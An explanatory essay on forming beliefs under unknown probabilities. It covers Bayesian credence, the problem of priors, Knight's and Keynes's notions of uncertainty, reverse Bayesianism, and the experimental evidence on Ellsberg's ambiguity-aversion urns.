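# How to Form Beliefs When the Probabilities Are Unknown

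## Credence, chance and a coin of unknown bias

Most beliefs come in degrees. A traveller may be nearly certain that the train will run, fairly confident that it will be late, and doubtful that it will be more than an hour late. Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how such degrees of belief should fit together and how they should change with new evidence. Bayesians usually write each degree of belief as a number and apply the mathematics of probability. This method is easiest to defend when someone can work out the numbers, as with dice, shuffled cards or a coin that has already been tossed thousands of times. It is much harder to defend when an agent must form a belief about an event without knowing its probability, and has too little evidence to favour one starting opinion over its rivals. Philosophers, statisticians and economists disagree about what a reasonable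 agent should believe in such cases, and about whether a single number can express it.

A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, usually expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A *chance* is a probability that an event has regardless of what anyone thinks about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a radium atom, which has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. In ordinary speech, people use "probability" for both, and also for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, as when a geologist calls a major Californian earthquake probable given the seismological record.

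An agent who knows the chance of an outcome should have a credence equal to that chance. *Imprecise Probabilities*, by Mahtani, gives the example of a pack of 52 cards, six of which are red picture cards. An agent who knows only that the pack is normal and well shuffled should have a credence of 6/52, or 3/26, that the top card is one of those six. The philosopher David Lewis generalised this as the Principal Principle: on the supposition that a proposition has chance *v*, an agent's credence in it should be *v*. The principle does not apply when the agent has better information about the outcome itself. For example, someone who has just seen a fair coin land heads should no longer have a credence of 0.5 that it landed heads.

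A *prior* is the set of credences an agent holds before taking a given body of evidence into account, and *conditionalisation* is the usual rule for moving on from it. In an example of Mahtani's, an agent about to run an experiment has a prior credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis H and 0.2 in getting the result E. Her credence that both H and E are true is 0.18, which makes her credence in H *given* E equal to 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9. If E then comes in, the rule makes 0.9 her new credence in H. In symbols:

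new Cr(X) = Cr(X | E) = Cr(X and E) / Cr(E)

Conditionalising on E means ruling out every possibility that E excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. The remaining possibilities therefore keep their old proportions. If the experiment fails to produce E, the same prior implies that her credence in H drops to 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4.

The *expected value* of a bet is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the agent's credences in the outcomes. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers a bet that wins 50 dollars if it rains and loses 4 dollars otherwise. If an agent's credence in rain is 0.2, the bet's expected value is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = 6.80 dollars. Refusing is worth nothing, so on the standard theory of rational choice she should accept. The calculation requires a numerical credence in rain, so unknown probabilities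 are as much a problem for the theory of choice as for the theory of belief.

### What the probability axioms settle

Most Bayesians require credences to obey the axioms of probability. No credence may fall below 0, a certain truth gets credence 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. The best-known defence of this requirement is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The argument assumes that an agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition A will find 75 dollars an acceptable price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if A is true. If she also has credence 0.30 in not-A, her credences add up to 1.05, and she will find 30 dollars an acceptable price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if A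 is false. The two tickets together cost 105 dollars and pay 100 dollars whatever happens, so if she buys both she loses 5 dollars. The table follows an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*.

| Ticket she buys | Net result if A is true (dollars) | Net result if A is false (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 100 if A; costs 75 | +25 | −75 |
| Pays 100 if not-A; costs 30 | −30 | +70 |
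| Both together | −5 | −5 |

If her credences had added up to 0.90 instead, a bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her for 90 dollars and collected 100. Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955 that no finite collection of bets guarantees a loss if the bets are priced by credences that satisfy the axioms.

It is less clear what the sure loss proves. An agent can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of both bets would give her a sure gain of 5 dollars. For such reasons, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* rejects the idea that incoherent credences are bad because they cost money. Ramsey and de Finetti understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. The example fits this reading well, because the two tickets together are worth exactly 100 dollars whatever happens, and she has priced them at 105. Philosophers who want a defence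 of coherence that doesn't involve betting argue from the accuracy of credences instead.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not determine the prior. The axioms set the credence in a certainty at 1 and in an impossibility at 0, but otherwise they only require credences to be consistent with one another. Suppose Ann and Ben know that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. Ann starts with a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, and Ben starts with a credence of 0.9 in the lower chance. If the coin lands heads, conditionalisation reduces Ann's credence in the lower chance to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.4, but Ben's only to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. Ann's credence that the next toss will land heads is then 0.52 and Ben's is about 0.43, yet neither is vulnerable to a Dutch book.

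Priors can differ in whether the same evidence raises or lowers a credence, as well as in how quickly it does so. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, most people expect the next one to be black too, but under some coherent priors those sightings leave the probability that the next is black unchanged, and under others they lower it. For example, an agent might be certain that a bag holds five black balls and five white ones. If she draws a black ball and keeps it out, her credence that the next is black falls from 1/2 to 4/9. The probability axioms allow her to treat ravens the same way.

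The problem of the priors, as Bayesians call it, is the question of what else should govern the starting point. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, considers it the most significant obstacle to any broadly Bayesian account of evidential support. The choice of prior often matters little when people share plenty of evidence, but it largely determines their conclusions when they have hardly any.

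### Two coins and a bag

In the first case, the agent knows that the coin is fair. She may also have watched a hundred tosses, about half of them heads. The Principal Principle explains why her credence that the next toss will land heads should be 0.5.

Now suppose the agent has a coin of wholly unknown bias. She has seen no tosses and knows nothing about how the coin was made or chosen, so for all she knows its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Many people still say her credence in heads should be 0.5, because nothing in her evidence favours heads over tails. The principle of indifference turns this reasoning into a rule. She then has the same credence for both coins, although she knows a good deal about the first and nothing about the second. Much of the dispute over unknown probabilities is about whether one number can properly describe both states of mind.

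The last case, now a standard example, is Elga's. A stranger approaches you in the street and starts pulling things out of a bag: a regular-sized tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will also be toothpaste? Elga considers 54, 91 and 18 per cent, and there is no evident reason to think any of them is right. The choice would matter to anyone pricing a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the next object is toothpaste, since the ticket would be worth 54, 91 or 18 dollars depending on the credence.

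Scarce evidence is only part of the problem with the bag. Elga contrasts it with two other cases. Hardly anything you know bears on whether 1984's total of human births was odd or even, yet your confidence that it was even should clearly be very close to 50 per cent. A biased coin that has landed heads in 83 per cent of several thousand patternless tosses gives you plenty of evidence, which points to a credence close to 0.83. The bag has neither the symmetry of odd and even nor the coin's long record of tosses.

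The bag gives the agent less to go on than the coin of unknown bias. With the coin, she knows the two outcomes and the full range of possible chances, and swapping heads for tails changes nothing in her evidence. With the bag, nobody has a settled list of what might come out. Dividing the possibilities into toothpaste and everything else suggests a probability of 1/2 for toothpaste, while dividing them into toothpaste, animals and other things suggests 1/3. Two of the first three objects were toothpaste, which presumably should affect her credence, though it is hard to say how much. There may not even be a chance for her to be ignorant of, because the contents of the bag are already fixed and the rest depends on what the stranger chooses to do.

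Many serious questions resemble the invented example of the bag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) opens with the question of whether the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who settled on a credence of 0.75 would struggle to explain why it was not 0.7497.

### What "I don't know the probability" can mean

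An agent who says she does not know the probability of heads may mean that she does not know the *chance*. This ignorance is common and often harmless, because she can still have a precise credence. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a bag in which each coin biased towards heads is paired with exactly one coin of the opposite bias. The agent has no idea whether the chance of heads is 0.2, 0.8 or something in between. Still, the make-up of the bag gives her a good reason for a credence of 0.5, and according to Mahtani, even James Joyce, a leading advocate of imprecise credences, permits that exact credence here.

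She may mean instead that she cannot tell what her own *credence* is. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, asks the reader to say within five seconds how likely it is that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will give exactly 425 heads. Most people would say something like "less than 1 per cent". (The true figure is about three in ten million.) Such a vague answer may come from haste, poor introspection or rounding, and the person may still have an exact credence, just as a marble has an exact mass even when crude scales give only a rough reading. Lyon contrasts this with the possibility that credences are more like clouds, whose mass even perfect instruments could not measure exactly because a cloud has no exact edge.

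The remaining possibility is that the *evidence* supports no particular credence, so the agent has no correct figure to discover, either in the world or in her own head. This is the sense in which unknown probabilities pose a problem for the theory of rational belief, and the philosopher Isaac Levi spent years distinguishing it from a failure of self-knowledge. *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (Levi 1985) uses "imprecise" for a definite credence that nobody can measure exactly, and "indeterminate" for a state of belief that contains no single definite credence. (The later literature mostly uses "imprecise" for both, or for the indeterminate kind alone.) Levi complained that Bayesians kept treating indeterminacy as imprecision. When a critic objected that an exact probability would be arbitrary, they replied that people cannot read off their own credences to many decimal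 places, which did not address the objection.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine improving the agent. Unlimited time, memory and self-knowledge would remove any difficulty in finding out or computing a credence, but they would not help her settle on a number in the toothpaste example. Elga observes that even if the believer had every computer and brain upgrade she could want, a very precise degree of belief would still seem to be a mistake, because the evidence is too unspecific to warrant one. Levi likewise thought that superhumans could refuse to settle on a number because of a "very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be unwarranted. More evidence, such as a look inside the bag, would help.

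Some philosophers deny that evidence can fall short in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schoenfield argued in 2012 that evidence always supports a precise credence, but that creatures with limited abilities are excused from finding it. On that view, the toothpaste case is like the five-second coin question. The encyclopedia entry replies that her argument shows only that *some* indeterminacy comes from complicated evidence and limited computing power. Elga describes the appeal of the unspecific-evidence view but rejects it. He concludes that a perfectly rational agent always has sharp credences, because he finds no acceptable account of how such an agent would act on unsharp ones. The disagreement remains unresolved. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) lists philosophers who permit an imprecise credence about the toothpaste and others who forbid it,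 and notes Carr's argument that a precise credence is permissible even when the evidence is imprecise.

An agent in this position could respond in four ways. She can assign a probability to each possible chance and use the weighted average as her credence. Objective Bayesians would have her adopt the prior that symmetry selects or, more generally, the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as her evidence allows. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can leave several priors reasonable, and let her choose among them. Defenders of imprecise credence represent her beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single number, so her credence in toothpaste might range from 0.1 to 0.8.

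## What counts as Knightian or radical uncertainty

Economists often call cases like the toothpaste bag "Knightian uncertainty", after the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all. If competition were perfect and everybody could foresee the future, rivals would bid up the price of labour and materials until costs equalled sales. A known probability of loss would not change this. In Knight's example, a steady proportion of champagne bottles burst during production, so the producer counts the breakage as a fixed cost and passes it on to customers. An insurer can treat house fires the same way by pooling thousands of houses, though the owner of a single house cannot. Knight concluded that profit must come from hazards that nobody can turn into a predictable cost.

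He therefore asked how people arrive at probabilities. With a perfect die they can calculate them, because the throws are alike in all relevant respects and the six faces are equally likely. Knight called this *a priori* probability and thought that business hardly ever offers it. Fire insurers rely on *statistical* probability. They group similar buildings and count how many burn, though the buildings are never exactly alike. Often there is no such group. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory cannot find enough similar decisions to tabulate, so he judges the prospects as best he can. Knight called this judgment an *estimate*. He used "risk" for hazards that people can measure by calculating or counting, and "uncertainty" for those they can only estimate.

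Knight did not think the boundary was sharp. Someone with loose enough standards of similarity could count how other factory extensions had turned out, or how often this manufacturer's judgement had been right. He doubted that anyone ever faces a decision with no basis of comparison.

### Did Knight deny that people have probabilities?

*Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (LeRoy and Singell, 1987) argues that Knight is usually misread as saying that an agent facing uncertainty has no probability for the outcome. Knight's text supports the paper on this point. He insisted that the manufacturer does judge probabilities, by forming an estimate and then estimating how likely it is to be correct. He added that when a decision stands alone, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. He even proposed "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty.

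LeRoy and Singell's own explanation is less secure. They think Knight meant situations in which insurance markets collapse, either because insured people take less care (moral hazard) or because those most likely to claim are keenest to buy (adverse selection). Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, find this too narrow. In the best-known model of adverse selection, sellers of used cars know better than buyers which cars are bad, but everyone agrees about what a bad car is. Langlois and Cosgel think Knight had in mind people who could not even say what the possible outcomes were. They rely heavily on his remark that estimates have no valid basis "for classifying instances". But Knight explains the remark by saying that the case is too unusual to group with others. Knight's manufacturer knows what success and failure would look like but has no record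 of comparable factory extensions.

On the most natural reading, then, Knight thought the manufacturer could assign a probability, but that it would have no objective basis. An agent can therefore have a credence under Knightian uncertainty, but whether her evidence supports it is a further question.

### Probabilities that are not numbers

John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability*, which also appeared in 1921. He took probability to be a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, which determines how confident someone with that evidence should be in the conclusion. He argued that many of these relations have no numerical value. For example, a walker is less likely to get home alive once a thunderstorm breaks, but if she knows no statistics about lightning, her evidence doesn't make her survival less likely by any definite amount.

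Keynes also thought that nobody could rank certain pairs of probabilities. Suppose three sets of experiments each support a different generalisation. One set is larger, another varies the conditions more carefully, and the third supports a claim of wider scope. Keynes saw no answer to the question of which generalisation is most probable, and he denied that they were equally probable. In his everyday example, the barometer is high but the clouds are black, and rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely. He advised anyone going for a walk in such weather to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella and to waste no time debating it.

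Keynes compared probability with similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather is more like one in blue morocco, which shares its leather, or one in red calf, which shares its colour, than one in blue calf. But there may be no answer to whether the blue morocco book or the red calf book is more like it. Keynes also pictured probabilities as points on several paths, all running from impossibility to certainty. Two probabilities are comparable if you can get from one to the other by moving only towards certainty. The numerical probabilities all lie on a single path. Because other paths can meet it, a probability with no number can be smaller than one with a number.

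On this view, a probability can be unknown because the evidence yields no number. A railway passenger who has never seen accident statistics may be in this position about her risk of dying on the journey. When she reads the statistics, she acquires a new probability based on new evidence, rather than discovering the value of her old one. A coin's chance of heads, by contrast, can be discovered, because the coin had its bias before anyone tossed it.

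Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, applied similar ideas to economic forecasts. In his sense of the word, roulette was not uncertain, life expectancy was slightly uncertain and the weather was moderately uncertain. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability in these cases: "We simply do not know." Keynes thought that investors, who have to act anyway, do so by assuming that the present will continue, trusting current prices and copying one another. He thought opinions formed on so little evidence were liable to change suddenly and violently.

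### A scale of uncertainty

Later writers have drawn the boundary in different places. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, rank cases by severity. Under mild uncertainty, an agent has enough information for a precise judgement. Under severe uncertainty, she has only enough for a partial or imprecise one. Economists call this "ambiguity" when it concerns matters of fact. Under ignorance, she has no relevant information. Bradley and Drechsler treat not knowing what *could* happen as a different kind of uncertainty, called state-space uncertainty. They also distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values, and uncertainty about the actual world from uncertainty about what would happen if things were otherwise.

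The economists John Kay and Mervyn King revived the older distinction in a book published in March 2020. In *Radical Uncertainty*, an article about the book, Kay explains that people can remove some uncertainty by finding out more, and can describe some of it with a probability distribution drawn from a stable process or a long record. He and King call the rest *radical uncertainty*. It can include events that people are able to imagine. Kay and King told readers to expect an epidemic caused by a virus that did not yet exist, but Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was.

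Writers now also use "Knightian" for milder cases than Knight's own. For example, *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, illustrates the term with a box of 300 balls, 100 of them red and the rest blue and green in undisclosed proportions. Daniel Ellsberg made such boxes famous by asking people to bet on them. Policy analysts speak of "deep uncertainty" when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to results, how probable the results are or how to value them.

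The table runs from the least severe case to the most severe.

| What the agent has to go on | Examples | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| Known chances | Roulette; a well-shuffled pack | Risk |
| Chances known only within bounds | Drawing a blue ball from the box of 300, where the chance is at most 2/3 | Ambiguity; "Knightian" in much recent economics |
| Known outcomes, wholly unknown chances | A coin of unknown bias | Ambiguity; "Knightian" in much recent economics |
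| Known outcomes, no model of the chances | The factory extension; a European war, as seen in 1937 | Uncertainty as Knight and Keynes used the word; radical; often deep |
| An incomplete list of outcomes | What the stranger will pull out of the bag; the effects of an invention nobody has thought of | State-space uncertainty or unawareness; radical; often deep |

The same situation can belong in more than one row, depending on the question. The agent can list both possible answers to "Will the next object be toothpaste?", but she has no complete list of answers to "What will the next object be?"

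### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The statistician Leonard Savage published the standard economic theory of decision-making in 1954. He illustrated it with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette and holds a sixth that may be rotten. She can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away, and she knows what each choice would lead to if the egg is good and if it is rotten. Savage called a problem like this a small world. Bradley and Drechsler point out that he knew many decisions don't fit this description, because the agent cannot list everything that might happen.

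One remedy is to complete the list of hypotheses with "something else", known as a *catch-all* hypothesis. Suppose an engineer is investigating a broken pump. Her credence is 0.6 that a seal has worn out, 0.3 that the motor has failed and 0.1 that the cause is something else. She then finds metal shavings in the oil. To conditionalise, she needs the *likelihood* of this evidence on each hypothesis, meaning how probable the shavings would be if that hypothesis were true. From her knowledge of pumps, she might estimate 0.2 for the seal and 0.1 for the motor. She has no usable estimate for "something else", because the likelihood depends on what the other cause is. The table shows how much her guess matters.

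| Her guess for the likelihood on "something else" | New credence: seal | New credence: motor | New credence: something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

(The rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) Either way, the seal is now four times as probable as the motor. She can tell from the evidence how the two named causes compare, but not how confident she should be in either.

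She could instead leave out the catch-all and make room for new possibilities as they occur to her. Conditionalisation gives her no guidance here, since it only rules possibilities out. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013 under the name *reverse Bayesianism*. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as a condition on any two events E and F that the agent was already aware of:

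new Cr(E) / new Cr(F) = old Cr(E) / old Cr(F)

Suppose the engineer has considered only the seal and the motor, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, when a colleague mentions that the inlet could be blocked. If she gives the blocked inlet a credence of 0.2, she must divide the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of three to two, giving 0.48 to the seal and 0.32 to the motor. If she later rules out the inlet, conditionalisation returns her credences to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule does not determine her credence in the blocked inlet, so 0.01 or 0.7 would satisfy it equally well.

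It is also not obvious that the old ratios should always survive. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, describe a mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Even if she learns nothing else, hearing of it may change what she believes about other mathematical claims. The rule also needs care when someone has a motive for raising a possibility. If the colleague sells inlet filters, his mentioning the inlet is evidence about his aims. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) deals with this in a model where one party chooses what to reveal to another. In that model, the rule covers only possibilities that the better-informed listener cannot rule out after considering the other party's incentives.

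The philosopher Chloé de Canson thinks that Bayesians never needed a special rule for growing awareness. On the *expansion* view, the agent adds new possibilities to the ones she already had. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), de Canson defends the *refinement* view, on which the agent divides possibilities she already had into finer ones. An engineer who started with 0.1 on "something else" can split it into, say, 0.04 for a blocked inlet and 0.06 for causes she still hasn't thought of. If she has learned nothing about the seal or the motor, her credences in them can stay at 0.6 and 0.3.

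The refinement view needs a catch-all hypothesis for the agent to divide. Critics call this a contrivance that only the refinement view requires, and they think nobody could justify a particular credence in so obscure a hypothesis. de Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, answers the charge of contrivance with a principle of humility, that no one should be completely certain about what she has not observed. An engineer who gave no credence to "neither the seal nor the motor" would be certain that one of them was to blame, so she needs the catch-all whether or not her awareness ever grows. As for justification, de Canson doubts that there is a clear line between obscure and transparent hypotheses, and argues that in any case such a line would not separate catch-alls from other hypotheses.

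Her argument from humility is strong, and it makes it reasonable to include a catch-all in a prior. Her reply about justification is less helpful to someone who wants a specific probability, because it shows only that catch-alls are no less justified than other hypotheses. In the same thesis she defends an account of justification on which no coherent credence about the unobserved is better justified than any other. Even if she is right, the engineer still has to guess how probable the shavings would be given an unimagined cause.

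### Why not give everything a number?

Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage gave economists a reason to drop Knight's distinction altogether. In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey measured belief by its effect on choice. A simple version of the method works even for the factory. Suppose the manufacturer can choose between a prize if the extension succeeds and the same prize if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. As the number of red balls rises from 0 to 100, he will at some point switch from backing the extension to backing the urn. If he switches at 40 red balls, his credence in success is 0.4.

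Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among actions meet certain conditions, she chooses as though she had a probability for every event and were maximising expected value, where an outcome's value is how much she wants it. Kay recounts that by the 1960s Milton Friedman was dismissing Knight's distinction as invalid, arguing that economists could treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

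But a switching point need not reflect a belief that the evidence supports. If the manufacturer has to choose at every mixture of balls, he will switch somewhere, even on a whim, and tomorrow he might switch at 55 instead of 40. Savage's conditions include *completeness*, which requires that the agent can rank any two actions, and Keynes's walker with the umbrella is a counterexample to it. Levi's defence of suspended judgement also applies here, because having to choose gives an agent no new evidence.

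Ordinary decisions reveal much less about credences than the urn method requires. If the extension would gain 3 million dollars or lose 1 million, going ahead shows at most that the manufacturer's credence in success is 1/4 or more. *A Treatise on Probability* makes the same point about Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. Before the American presidential election of 1912, Lloyd's quoted 60 per cent to insure against a win for Wilson, 30 per cent for Taft and 20 per cent for Roosevelt. A broker who sold equal cover against each win would collect 110 and pay out 100 whichever of the three won, so the rates made commercial sense even though they were not anyone's considered probabilities.

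Keynes found a similar gap in the law courts. In 1911 the Court of Appeal heard the case of a woman who had reached the last fifty in a newspaper beauty competition with twelve prizes, but had lost her chance of an interview through the organiser's fault. The jury had put her loss at 100 pounds, and the court held that the jury could assess the damages. The obvious estimate of her chance of a prize is 12/50, but that leaves out the judge's taste and the fact that she had come top of her district. The court needed a number to compensate her and got one by ignoring some of the evidence, which Keynes called rough justice.

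Kay instead replies to the subjectivists that rational people do not bet on most things. That doesn't help the manufacturer, who must either build the extension or not. Kay also says it is meaningless to assign a probability of 0.7 to Philadelphia being the capital of Pennsylvania, because either it is or it isn't. This reasoning would rule out ordinary credences about every settled fact, and a defender of Knightian uncertainty doesn't need to go that far.

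The subjectivists also disagreed with one another more than the textbooks suggest. In *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties*, Feduzi, Runde and Zappia use two neglected writings, from 1938 and 1967, to argue that de Finetti himself made room for uncertainty within a subjective theory. The standard economic model implies that insurers would cover every hazard if they could always rely on a precise subjective probability, yet they often refuse to insure against terrorist attacks or large environmental disasters. The model's defenders attribute these refusals to other obstacles, such as transaction costs and customers who know more than the insurer, but industry reports often cite unknown probabilities as the reason.

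Some Bayesians keep the distinction between risk and uncertainty but give it a new basis. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in *A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty* (2015), represent uncertainty as an agent's subjective belief about an unknown quantity that governs her future income. The agent has precise probabilities throughout. Her beliefs count as uncertain because no objective test could show whether they are right. They can also make her so cautious that an outside observer would think her too conservative. This concedes most of what Knight wanted. Both sides can now accept that some probabilities have much better support than others, but they disagree about whether a rational agent needs a probability when that support is missing.

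### Placing a new case

To place a new case on the scale, you first word the question exactly and list the possible answers. If the decision depends on what "something else" might contain, the list is incomplete. Otherwise, you choose a probability for one of the answers and a rival figure 20 percentage points away, then look for evidence against the rival. If a known physical symmetry or a long record of similar cases rules it out, the case is close to ordinary risk. If there is a stable process with a definite chance but the evidence fits both figures, the chance is unknown, though there may be bounds on it. If there is no such process, and the only objection to the rival is that it feels wrong, the case is Knightian in the original sense. Being able to name a price for a bet is not evidence for either figure.

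If a publisher puts the probability that a first novel will sell more than 10,000 copies at 5 per cent, her records of several hundred first novels may well be enough to rule out 25 per cent. If she asks whether most novels will still be printed on paper in 2080, she can list both answers, but she could not use her records to decide whether 40 or 60 per cent was the better figure. If she asks what people will be reading instead of paper novels, she cannot list all the possible answers.

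## Ellsberg's urns and what they show

Savage's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences meet his conditions. Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described simple bets on which many thoughtful people violate those conditions. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in proportions you don't know. You will draw one ball at random. The table shows what four bets on its colour pay, in dollars.

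| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. On red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2. On black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| 3. On red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| 4. On black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2/3 |

You choose between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4. Ellsberg reported that people very often pick bet 1 and bet 4, the two with known chances of winning. Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*. People who prefer the unknown chances are *ambiguity seeking*, and people who have no preference are *ambiguity neutral*.

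Suppose someone strictly prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. Each bet pays either 100 dollars or nothing, so an agent who maximises expected value will prefer whichever bet she thinks more likely to win. If P stands for her credences, her two preferences imply:

Bet 1 over bet 2: P(red) > P(black)

Bet 4 over bet 3: P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. The first preference requires a credence below 1/3 in black, and the second requires a credence below 1/3 in yellow, but the two credences must add up to 2/3. A dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern, because the bets have only two possible payoffs.

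These preferences violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If two actions have the same payoff in some event, the choice between them should not depend on what that payoff is. When the ball is yellow, bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing, while bets 3 and 4 both pay 100 dollars. When it isn't yellow, bet 3 pays the same as bet 1, and bet 4 the same as bet 2. So the two choices differ only in what you get if the ball is yellow, and within each choice that amount is the same for both bets. According to the principle, anyone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 should also prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

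Someone who thought the bets in each pair equally good could pick 1 and 4 on a whim without breaking the principle. But many of the people Ellsberg questioned would still rather bet on red than on yellow with one red ball removed, so they did not think those two bets equally good.

### The version with two urns

In Ellsberg's other example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn. But they would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture, whether the winning colour is red or black. If these preferences revealed credences, red and black would each have a credence below 1/2 in the second urn, although one of them is certain to come up. The preference weakened somewhat but persisted when Ellsberg supposed that the subject had already drawn two red balls and two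 black ones from the second urn.

Keynes and Knight had both described similar cases in 1921. Keynes thought the probability of drawing a white ball was 1/2 for either of two such urns, but that this conclusion had more *weight*, meaning more evidence behind it, when the mixture was known. Knight compared two people betting on one urn, only one of whom knew the mixture. He thought the other would in practice have to bet as though the colours were equally likely. Most people in Ellsberg's example do not behave as Knight expected.

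### How common the pattern is

Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally and called for controlled experiments. Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*, cite a tally of later studies in which ambiguity-averse responses averaged 66 per cent across ten two-urn studies but only 27 per cent across seven single-urn studies. Someone who had to choose and did so at random would pick bets 1 and 4 a quarter of the time, so 27 per cent is weak evidence of ambiguity aversion. The single urn is also the more direct test of the sure-thing principle.

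Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, expected to find plenty of ambiguity aversion and wanted to know which decision rule best explained it. They replaced the balls with cards and varied the share of red ones. They used a series of choices to find the share of red at which each subject switched between betting on red and betting on black, and, separately, between the two-colour bets. A subject who obeys the sure-thing principle switches at the same share both times. If she also thinks the two unknown colours equally likely, that share is 1/3. An ambiguity-averse subject accepts slightly worse odds to get a known chance, so she switches below 1/3 on the one-colour bets and above 1/3 on the two-colour bets.

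About a third of the observations were close to 1/3 on both counts, and no rival theory predicted the results as well. In the best-fitting model, subjects were basically neutral. They strayed towards the known chance 20 per cent of the time when they could, and towards the unknown chance 10 per cent of the time.

Some earlier experimenters found more aversion partly because they asked only one question. If Binmore and colleagues had judged from the one-colour bets alone in the last version of the card experiment, they would have classed 73 per cent of the observations as strongly averse. From the two-colour bets alone, the figure would have been 48 per cent. They suspect that, because the separate chances of black and white are unknown, some subjects did not notice that the chance of "black or white" is known.

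That explanation did not survive the follow-up. Voorhoeve and colleagues told some subjects the exact chance, or range of chances, for every bet, and this made little difference. Across all versions, about 45 per cent of choices were at least weakly averse, meaning that the subject switched at a lower share of red on the one-colour bets than on the two-colour bets. About 30 per cent were strongly averse, with the two switching points on opposite sides of 1/3. Each subject also answered essentially the same questions four times. The table divides 400 subjects by how consistent their answers were and shows the percentage of choices that fit each attitude. (The columns add up to more than 100 because some answers fit two attitudes.)

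| Attitude | Most consistent subjects | Moderately consistent | Least consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse (at least weakly) | 45 | 44 | 43 |
| Neutral | 63 | 45 | 34 |
| Seeking (at least weakly) | 11 | 22 | 33 |

Ambiguity seeking looks largely like indecision, since it was three times as common among the least consistent subjects. Ambiguity aversion was equally common in all three consistency groups, so carelessness does not explain it. But the most consistent subjects were more often neutral than averse.

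The findings are less settled outside the standard bets. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's review, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), reports mixed results on what strengthens or weakens these attitudes, on the psychology behind them and on how they relate to behaviour outside the laboratory. It did find that people respond differently to losses, and many studies report less aversion to ambiguity when subjects stand to lose money. Voorhoeve and colleagues found no such shift when they gave subjects £25 in plastic coins and let them bet to avoid losing £20.

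### Is the pattern a mistake?

The best evidence that many people are simply confused comes from Halevy's *Ellsberg Revisited* (2007). He showed 142 subjects four boxes of ten balls, each ball red or black. They chose a colour to bet on in each box and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A winning bet paid 2 Canadian dollars for 104 of the subjects and 20 for the other 38.

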